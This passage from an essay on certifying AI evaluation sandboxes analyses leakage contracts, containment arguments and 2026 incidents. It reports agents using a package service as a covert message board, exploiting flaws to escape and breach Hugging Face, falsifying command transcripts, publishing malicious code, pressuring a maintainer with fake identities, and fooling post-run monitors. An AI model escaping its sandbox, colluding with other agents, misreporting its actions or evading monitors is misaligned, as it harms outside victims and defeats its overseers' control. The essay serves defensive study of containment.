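Researchers have responded by making such lists explicit. In *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, Reineke (2026) describes a leakage contract as a statement of what each instruction may reveal through side channels. A contract is *sound* if it captures every leak that a specified attacker could observe. More exactly, any two runs that start with the same hidden state and look the same under the contract must also look the same to the attacker.

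Reineke's example is a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide one number by another, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The attacker can see when each instruction finishes. A contract is sound if it allows division to reveal the divisor, but not if it allows division to reveal only the number being divided. Under the second contract, dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 should look identical to the attacker, but the two divisions take different times.

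Somebody can prove that this list is complete, relative to a model of the processor and of the attacker. So far, the methods for checking full contracts work only on relatively simple processors with open designs. Commercial designs are usually secret, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even their manufacturers to verify with current methods.

Outside researchers therefore test commercial chips by looking for behaviour that a proposed contract doesn't allow. They have found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. One group began with a simple model and revised it whenever a test revealed a leak that the model hadn't predicted. However, a contract that fits all the tests so far may still miss a leak.

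The tool LeaSyn combines the two approaches. It uses tests to propose a contract for an open processor, then proves that the contract is sound. People still have to suggest what might leak, but if they forget something important, the proof should fail instead of producing a false certificate. This improves on an inventory compiled by hand. It would help a laboratory whose sandbox ran on such a processor, but few laboratories would choose one for a demanding evaluation.

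### The argument from computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that mathematics rules out certified containment. They base their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

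Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always decide whether running program R on input D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, and conclude that containing such a machine is "incomputable". The same reasoning applies to sending a message as to causing harm, so no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send one.

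The theorem is correct, but it concerns a procedure that works for all programs, and a certifier has to assess only one sandbox. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this objection. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have verified a particular operating system, though they cannot verify all possible programs.

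CSER also suggests building an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, but this is less helpful for a cybersecurity evaluation, where the agent usually needs a command shell. The certifier doesn't need to predict the agent, though, because a proof of noninterference concerns the boundary, which can be small and fixed even if the agent isn't.

The theorem also assumes the isolation that a certifier has to establish. In the proof, running T does no harm by itself because a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world", as Alfonseca and colleagues write. Engineers have to isolate a real computer, and they may have missed a channel.

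The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unlimited memory. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a real computer with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states, which could all be checked in principle, but not in practice. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of states, which is the number for ten bytes of memory. A million computers each checking a billion states per second would still need about 38 years to check that many.

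Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the distinction more formally in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Certifying a property is decidable for one fixed, finite system but undecidable across all possible finite systems. Even the decidable case may take an impractical amount of computing. A certificate for today's sandbox is therefore mathematically possible, but no general method can extend it to every sandbox that might replace it.

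The worst case need not apply to a system designed to be easy to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that hardness results of this kind don't make every restricted system hard to check. The seL4 proofs can cover a kernel with far more than 2⁸⁰ states because they deal with each kind of step instead of each state.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that an undecidable problem can have an answer at any fixed size. They discuss the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most that a very simple program of a given size can write before it stops. When they wrote, nobody had settled the case of programs with five states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it with a computer-checked proof.

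Even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal a channel that the description of the sandbox left out. Computability theory deals with what follows from a complete description, but the certifier doesn't know whether the description is complete.

### When the agent knows more than the certifier

An AI sandbox differs from most certified systems because the agent inside it might search for flaws that the inspector missed, and the agent may be better at searching than the inspector was. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the incident that the company described in August 2026.

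The certifier has to find every path, but the agent needs only one. Suppose a sandbox has 20 unintended channels, and the certifier has a 90% chance of finding each. On average, two will remain. If the agent independently has the same 90% chance of finding each channel, the probability that it finds at least one that the certifier missed is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

Equal ability is therefore not enough if each side searches once. If the certifier runs three independent searches, the probability falls to about 2%.

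The best reply to the asymmetry is that certifiers can use capable models too, and run them many times. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the strongest evidence for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla find 22 security-sensitive bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla says it has found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and this model can't. It argues that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders, who until now have had to search a large program while attackers concentrated on finding one flaw.

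Mozilla also writes that "the defects are finite", and Lampson thought the same of channels. Both are surely right, but people can know that a list is finite without knowing whether they have completed it. Anyone who had declared Firefox clean after the first 22 fixes would have missed hundreds of defects. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the change to more capable models and better techniques for using them, and either could improve again after a certifier has signed off.

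Certifiers can at least estimate how much they have missed by comparing independent searches, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one search finds n₁ channels, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searches find 18 and 20 channels, with 15 in common, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 18 × 20 / 15 = 24. Together the searches have found 23, so perhaps one is left. But the formula assumes that every channel is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two runs of the same model will tend to find the same easy channels and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. It would be better to have a different model, or a person with a different background, do the second search.

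The model that does the searching may also be untrustworthy. Alfonseca and colleagues see mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another is safe, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor capable enough for the job would itself need a supervisor. These objections are weaker if the model only has to produce evidence. People can confirm a channel it reports, and a small, trusted program can check a proof it writes. They can't confirm a report that nothing is left to find, because the model may have missed a channel or withheld it.

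Mozilla doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability in software like Firefox, because people designed it in parts they could understand. It warns that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for humans to follow. A sandbox's builders can keep the software at its boundary simple enough to avoid that problem. They have much less control over the processor, and neither they nor their models can search a design the manufacturer keeps secret.

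## Whether a listed channel carries only what the list says

In two evaluation incidents in July 2026, the channel that mattered was one the evaluators had opened on purpose. A complete list would have included it, but the evaluators would still have been wrong about what would pass through it. Listing every channel is therefore not enough to make a sandbox closed in the engineering sense, which also requires knowing the resultants.

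### The package service at OpenAI

Agents often need packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public collections. To keep the agents in its sandboxes from contacting those collections directly, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetched packages from the internet and stored them for the agents. In its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through this service. A list of the sandbox's channels could well have described this one the same way.

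On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have a copy, and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 13, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own, using the package service as a message board.

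OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for fetching packages. The same credentials let them leave files that others could read, so no agent had to exploit a flaw to do this.

By May 26, agents had also found a flaw in the service that got them online, partly with the help of information on the message board. On June 26, other agents used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the service. They then used the service so heavily that it stopped working on July 4. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credentials, blocked the weakness it had found and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

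The board was back the next day, with messages in folder names instead of files. Agents had also regained internet access by July 9, again through previously unknown flaws.

Most of them were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. They suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold something useful about the benchmark. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access on several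 clusters of computers in less than 13 hours.

### The tasks behind the messages

No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

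Nobody could have predicted this from an inventory that described only the package service. OpenAI knew which tasks it was putting into the sandbox, but it did not know which were unsolvable, or that agents stuck on those tasks would find other uses for the service. With the same settings, the channel carried different things depending on the task and the token limit. Its inventory entry would have to list the tasks and models it had been assessed for.

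The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already worked out the correct flags from published code. But they had also read that the benchmark checks whether a model used the intended weakness, so they kept looking for a way around that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

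### How much the board carried

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. It also estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

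The part of the package service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. Of the other 18.8 million, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package use. By that estimate, ordinary use accounted for fewer than 940,000 entries, fewer than the agents' messages and file pieces. The 5% figure comes from an initial inspection, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, which led to some errors. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for ordinary package use to account for most of the entries.

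The messages made every other weakness more serious. Suppose 1,000 agents each have the same small chance of finding a way out of their sandboxes. If they can share what they find, we should assume that once one agent finds a way out, all of them will use it.

| Chance that one agent finds a way out | Average number that get out if isolated | Average number that get out if they share |
|---|---|---|
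| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | About 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 630 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Nearly 1,000 |

An evaluator who tested one sandbox at a time would measure the risk in the middle column. The real agents didn't share perfectly, and some refused to take part, but others passed on credentials and working methods. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

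### Unintended content and onward paths

The package service carried content it wasn't meant to carry, and it also gave access to systems beyond it. Either failure could have happened without the other. Agents could have exchanged notes through a service with no internet connection, and a single agent could have reached the internet through a service that no other agent used.

Unintended content in a permitted channel is an old problem. A package request is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill in his example, which could carry hidden data. But the agents left their notes in storage they shared, which made it a storage channel, rather than hiding them in package requests. A single inventory entry, "package service", would have covered both channels.

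Kemmerer's matrix might have separated fetching packages from passing notes, because it lists shared resources rather than their intended uses. The service's stored contents would have had a row. METR reports that agents first noticed one another because they could see which packages others had fetched, so even ordinary use would have marked that row with both an R (reference) and an M (modify). OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, so an analyst would have had a reason to flag that row. This works only if the boundary is drawn around each sandbox, because the notes never cross a boundary drawn around all the sandboxes and the package service together.

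Other permitted channels at OpenAI also carried things they shouldn't have. Some tasks had limited web access through a separate service. On May 26, agents used that service, along with Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a program there that relayed their requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

Transcripts are the output evaluators most want from a sandbox, and they need to be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records.

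Lampson's transitivity rule applies to the onward path, so OpenAI had to either confine the package service or trust it. The service needed the internet to fetch packages, so OpenAI could not confine it as tightly as the agents and had to trust it not to help them get out. That trust was misplaced because of the unknown flaws. OpenAI's conclusion is close to Lampson's. It warns that shared services can provide "transitive paths" out of a sandbox, and it now forbids both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk work.

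The rule applies at every step. Agents went from the package service to the internet, then to an application that somebody was running on the cloud provider Modal, and from there to Hugging Face. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and used one of them to store data. Nobody can confine the whole internet, so once a shared service is connected to it, the evaluator can only trust the service, restrict the connection from outside, or cut the connection.

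A shared service can also connect runs that take place at different times. Lampson's total isolation would have ruled this out, but the package service kept whatever agents left in it. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material from the earlier activity in the service's storage and used it to become administrators again. An inventory made for one run would not show this path, because it began in a run that had already finished.

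### Open internet access at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute's incident was simpler because it involved no flaw in the sandbox. From July 25 to July 28, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

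In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, apparently in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and sent messages and files to real people. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases this depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

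One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol reusing a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had exposed. The agents used GitHub much like the message board at OpenAI, except that GitHub is a public website.

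None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had configured the sandbox to let them use the internet. The authorised target was the simulated network, and the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But it didn't specify what the agents could and could not do on the open internet. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

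AISI therefore knew about the channel, its purpose and its settings, but it says it did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to target real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An entry such as "Internet access, for downloading tools" gives the channel's purpose, but the possible results of internet access are far too varied to list.

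The engineering definition allows resultants that are merely knowable within a specific time, and AISI catalogued the 19 actions afterwards. But by then the malicious code had been on a public website and at least one outsider had run it, fortunately in a secure environment. Being knowable offers protection only if the time allowed is shorter than the time a resultant needs to do harm, which may be a few minutes for an email to a stranger.

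### Whether tighter limits would have been enough

A supporter of inventories could reply that listing channels is sound but these channels were badly specified. An inventory should specify what each channel may carry, and those limits should then be enforced. With narrower permissions, separate credentials for each run, and checks on content, the package service would have delivered only packages and AISI's internet connection only tools.

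This is a strong reply to AISI's incident, because a sandbox can let an agent download tools without letting it create accounts, send email or propose changes to other people's code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but not by what followed. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges.

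A list of approved websites would not be enough, because GitHub supplies many of the tools an agent might need and is also where the agent proposed the malicious code. The controls would have to distinguish downloading from posting on the same site. They would also make the test less realistic, because a human attacker can use the whole internet. AISI opened the connection partly for that realism.

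Separate credentials for OpenAI's package service might have prevented the message board in May, if each set gave access only to its own run's files. They would also have made it easier to see which agent had written what. But the board returned in July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credentials from new sandboxes. According to METR, posting on the new board took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. A separate copy of the service for each run would have been a better fix, because separate credentials don't help much if everyone who holds them can see the same storage.

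OpenAI had also narrowed the permitted requests before the board returned. It may not have narrowed them enough, but a shared cache is hard to restrict this way. The cache keeps copies of what its users request, so even a read request can leave a trace for the next user. An evaluator could grant access that looks read-only and still leave a storage channel open.

Content checks would probably have caught this board, since the agents made little effort to disguise their messages and tens of thousands of messages in a package store should stand out. A check that recognises only obvious messages would be less useful against an agent trying to avoid it. Even if a strict check allows only approved packages, the agent can still send a little information through its choice of which packages to request and when.

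None of these measures deals directly with unknown flaws in the service. If the service decides which internet addresses it contacts, an agent that takes over the service can change that decision. A separate firewall that let the service reach only a few package collections would still have applied after the agents took over the service. It might not have stopped the notes, but it would have made the path to Hugging Face much harder to find.

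Better instructions would help too. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would remain, and one is enough to find a path and post it. AISI (2026) said in its October follow-up that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

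OpenAI eventually removed the package service from these sandboxes. An evaluator can instead install a fixed set of packages before the run starts, so the agent has no service to write to or pass through. But the evaluator has to predict what every task will need, and a wrong guess can make a task impossible. The notes in May began with an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach.

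## Whether the running environment matches the list

Removing the package service from a sandbox's design helps only if people then build and run the sandbox as designed. In a series of incidents at Irregular, internet access, the most obvious channel, was open even though anyone compiling an inventory would have marked it as blocked.

### The open path at Irregular

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever got online during tests that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. Their prompts described a simulation without internet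 access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open, and neither company knew.

The models were looking for flags hidden on fictional companies' networks:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target in four runs, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
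- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

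Anthropic says the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every internet path before the evaluations, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

Checking the paths would have been by far the most efficient method. If the path was open in every run of the affected scenarios, a simple connection test would have found it in the first run. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations produced an incident, so waiting for a model to do harm would have taken more than 10,000 runs on average. The harmless runs were not evidence that the internet was blocked.

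Irregular's customers OpenAI and Meta were also affected. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. That model's prompt had also ruled out internet access. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026), and a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). People familiar with the matter told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed another company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta does not seem to have published its own account.

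The fourth Anthropic incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

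METR agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, but does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026.

### Why lists and systems come apart

It is still unclear how the real website came to share a name with Irregular's fictional company. Irregular attributes the match to a human oversight, but also says that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains appear all the time. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are three different explanations: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking its environments would directly address only the third.

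Woodward's distinction matters for certification because different mismatches need different checks.

| How the mismatch arises | Example | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the system up wrongly | Irregular's environment had internet access from the start of a run | A test of the actual system before its first use |
| Someone changes the system later | An engineer updates a shared service without knowing that the sandbox depends on it | A new test after every change |
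| The surroundings change | Somebody registers a website under a fictional company's name | Repeated checks of the outside world |
| The agent changes the system | Agents at OpenAI created administrator accounts for themselves | Monitoring during the run |

A common way to keep a system in its certified state is to record a digital fingerprint of its configuration and block the system from starting if the fingerprint has changed. This would catch many later changes, but not an error that predates the fingerprint. If the certifier had fingerprinted a sandbox with its internet access left open, the check would have passed every time and kept that access open.

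A fingerprint also wouldn't reveal a new website, because nothing in the sandbox has changed. But the website matters only if the agent can reach it. An evaluator who blocks the internet doesn't have to keep track of what other people put there, so a certificate that relies on a tested block should stay accurate longer than one that relies on a list of safe names.

Like any start-up check, a fingerprint also misses what the agent does afterwards. On July 19, OpenAI's agents set up new public connection points in the company's cloud systems, which could have let internet traffic reach some of its internal infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. These changes would have made an accurate starting inventory wrong before the runs ended.

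### Several organisations, one boundary

Anthropic attributes the open path to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In the prompt it supplied, Anthropic said there was no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied had it. Each company could have had an accurate description of its own part and still been wrong about the whole setup. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions.

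A certificate would also need to name one organisation responsible for the whole boundary. Otherwise, the developer can assume the evaluator has closed a path while the evaluator assumes the developer wants it open. This mistake is easy to make because Irregular sometimes provides controlled internet access to make its tests realistic.

Sharing an environment also spreads its errors. Irregular's misconfiguration affected models from three competing developers, including four from Anthropic. One proper check could have protected all of them. But if a certifier had approved the environment based on its design documents, all three developers might have relied on the same wrong certificate, and each might have had less reason to check for itself.

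Irregular describes the disclosures as one issue that came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. If Anthropic is right, the open path was probably not limited to one scenario. A certifier who found it in one should therefore have withdrawn approval from every environment built the same way until somebody had tested them all.

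### The agent as a detector

The agents had evidence of the mismatch long before anyone else did. The internal research model spent a significant part of its run testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and revised that conclusion only later.

An evaluator cannot rely on a model to stop when it notices that the sandbox is open. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its most recent model had done so. By September it was less confident, because when researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. The original decision to stop may have been lucky. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the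 time, and only after stating correctly that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure may therefore not carry over to real systems, but it is still far too high for an evaluator to depend on the model's restraint instead of closing the path.

Evaluators could at least make it easy for an agent to stop and report. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A working abort option that triggered an alert might have revealed the open path about six months before Anthropic began its review.

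### How long the mismatches lasted

The engineering definition of a closed system requires every resultant to be known, or knowable, "within a specific time". The 2026 incidents show how long it took in practice to learn the resultants.

| Case | Unintended activity began | Recognised | Stopped | Time until recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's January incident | January | August | The run had already ended | Six to eight months |
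| Irregular, Anthropic's other three incidents | April, for the earliest | July 24 | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23 | 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest |
| Irregular, OpenAI's incident | Date not published | By July 29 | By August 4 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, message board | May 12 | In part from late May, and its link to the break-in on July 20 | July 20 | Up to 69 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | July 20 | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on July 19 | 9 days |
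| AISI, actions on the open internet | July 25 | July 28 | July 28, within about an hour of the alert | 3 days |

AISI did best, largely because its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Even at AISI, nearly all the delay came before the alert. AISI says it found the activity through general security monitoring, and that a monitor designed to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

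Stopping can also take longer than the table shows. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. To stop everything, an operator needs a complete list of what is running, which can be as hard to compile as a list of channels.

Most of these discoveries also depended on somebody else's. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved. Its announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which led Anthropic to notify Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Without the Hugging Face break-in,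 the open path at Irregular might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Whether an unread log makes something knowable

A defender of the definition could point out that it requires the resultants to be "knowable", not "known". Anthropic had kept a transcript of the January run, so anyone with access could have read it the same day and seen what the model had done. On this reading, the sandbox met that part of the definition even during the roughly seven months when nobody looked.

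A resultant is knowable in a useful sense only if the operator has enough people or software to find it in the time allowed, and the amount of material makes that difficult. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to read them. Ten minutes would often be too little, since the runs in the four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity.

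Software can read faster, but it can be wrong. Anthropic's first search used AI agents and missed the January incident. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's transcripts, and its data also left out a small part of the activity. Anthropic later tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents. The ones that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI attack, because Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, catch such behaviour reliably.

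Network records are less open to interpretation. If a sandbox should have no internet access, a monitor can raise an alarm at the first connection to the internet, without having to judge whether the agent is attacking a real company or a fictional one. Detecting a connection is much easier than telling unacceptable attacks from authorised ones.

Someone may also read the record without understanding it, or without telling the right people. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July were still unaware of the board's existence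 or significance. Some people at OpenAI had the information, but those deciding whether to resume the evaluations did not. A usable definition therefore has to specify who must know, and that person needs the authority to stop the run.

### What time limit would be useful

Checking for losses once a day can be enough when the possible loss is limited, as with a shop till, which can lose only the money in it. An agent with internet access has no such limit on the harm it can do in a day. Discovering the harm later still lets the operator warn the victims and repair the sandbox, but it does not contain the harm.

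For containment, the time allowed has to depend on how quickly harm can follow. Let d be the time from the moment something unexpected crosses the boundary until a person or monitor notices, a the time needed to decide what to do, and s the time needed to stop everything involved. If h is the shortest time in which the crossing could lead to harm, the operator needs

d + a + s < h

In July, OpenAI's agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems about 76 hours after they first regained internet access. OpenAI had that long to notice and stop them, but it took more than 11 days to notice. Its new targets are to notify staff within 30 minutes and rule out a false alarm within another 30, which is well under 76 hours.

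Responders would have been too slow if they had been alerted only when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI. Fifteen systems ran the package in about an hour, or one every four minutes if they were evenly spaced, so even a response within ten minutes would probably have come after two of them had run it. PyPI's automatic security systems eventually removed the package without anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knowing. Before the upload, the model had tried and failed to get a phone number, then found an email provider and registered an account, so an alarm at its first contact with the internet would have come much earlier.

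When the clock starts therefore matters as much as how long it runs. OpenAI's 30 minutes begin when its monitoring system flags something worrying, so the target doesn't limit how long detection takes. Reporting laws have a similar weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the duty to report begins only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. Under such a law, an operator can avoid missing the deadline by never looking for incidents.

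Under a useful definition, the delay would begin when something crosses the boundary. Nobody can time a crossing that goes unnoticed, but a certifier can arrange a harmless one without warning the staff and measure how long they take to stop the run. The certificate could then state the longest delay found in repeated trials, provided the operator runs new trials whenever the monitoring changes.

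For some resultants, no delay is short enough. If an agent sends out a password or a stolen file, the harm may be done as soon as someone receives it, so h is practically zero. The operator therefore has to hold such a message at the boundary until its contents have been checked. This is practical for a results file that evaluators will read the next morning, but much less so for an agent that needs live internet access.

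Where a sandbox should have no internet access, software can cut any unexpected connection and end the run without waiting for a person. False alarms will end some runs, but they waste little work. If they ended 1 in 100 20-hour runs, the evaluator would lose at most 12 minutes of work per run on average.

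## How much leakage a certificate could allow

No certifier could truthfully promise that a running sandbox leaks nothing, so a certificate would have to limit how much information may leak. The certifier would then have to show that the sandbox can't exceed that limit.

### Why small effects still count

Lampson pointed out that if a confined program has any effect, however small, on what an outsider can observe, it can use a suitable code to send a message reliably. A smaller effect only makes the message slower. His less demanding alternative to masking was to bound each channel's capacity, the highest rate at which information can cross it with as few errors as the receiver wants.

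Repetition is the simplest way to overcome noise. Suppose a signal has 1% of the power of the noise around it, so that a single reading tells the receiver almost nothing. If the sender repeats the signal 1,000 times and the receiver averages the readings, most of the noise cancels out, and the signal ends up ten times as powerful as the noise that remains. Other codes are more efficient, and the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the limit for all of them:

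C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, and S and N are the average power of the signal and the noise. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies the channel can carry, which limits how quickly the signal can change. The formula assumes random noise spread evenly over those frequencies. With a bandwidth of 1 Hz and a signal that has 1% of the noise's power,

C = 1 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 bits per second

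That comes to about 1,240 bits a day. A signal a hundred times weaker could still carry about 12 bits a day. Shielding, filtering and added noise can reduce such a channel's capacity below any limit the certifier chooses, but not to zero.

Older security documents, including the Orange Book, call this rate "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang (1994) object in *Covert Channels* that bandwidth is a different property. Confusing the two could matter in a certificate, because a channel with a bandwidth of 1 Hz can carry more than 6 bits per second if the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise.

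### What a given rate could reveal

Whether a rate is acceptable depends on the size of the secret.

| Secret | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 11 minutes | About 1 minute | Under 1 second |
| 512-bit key | 85 minutes | Under 9 minutes | About 5 seconds |
| Page of 2,000 characters | Nearly 2 days | About 4.5 hours | Under 3 minutes |
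| Terabyte of model weights | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

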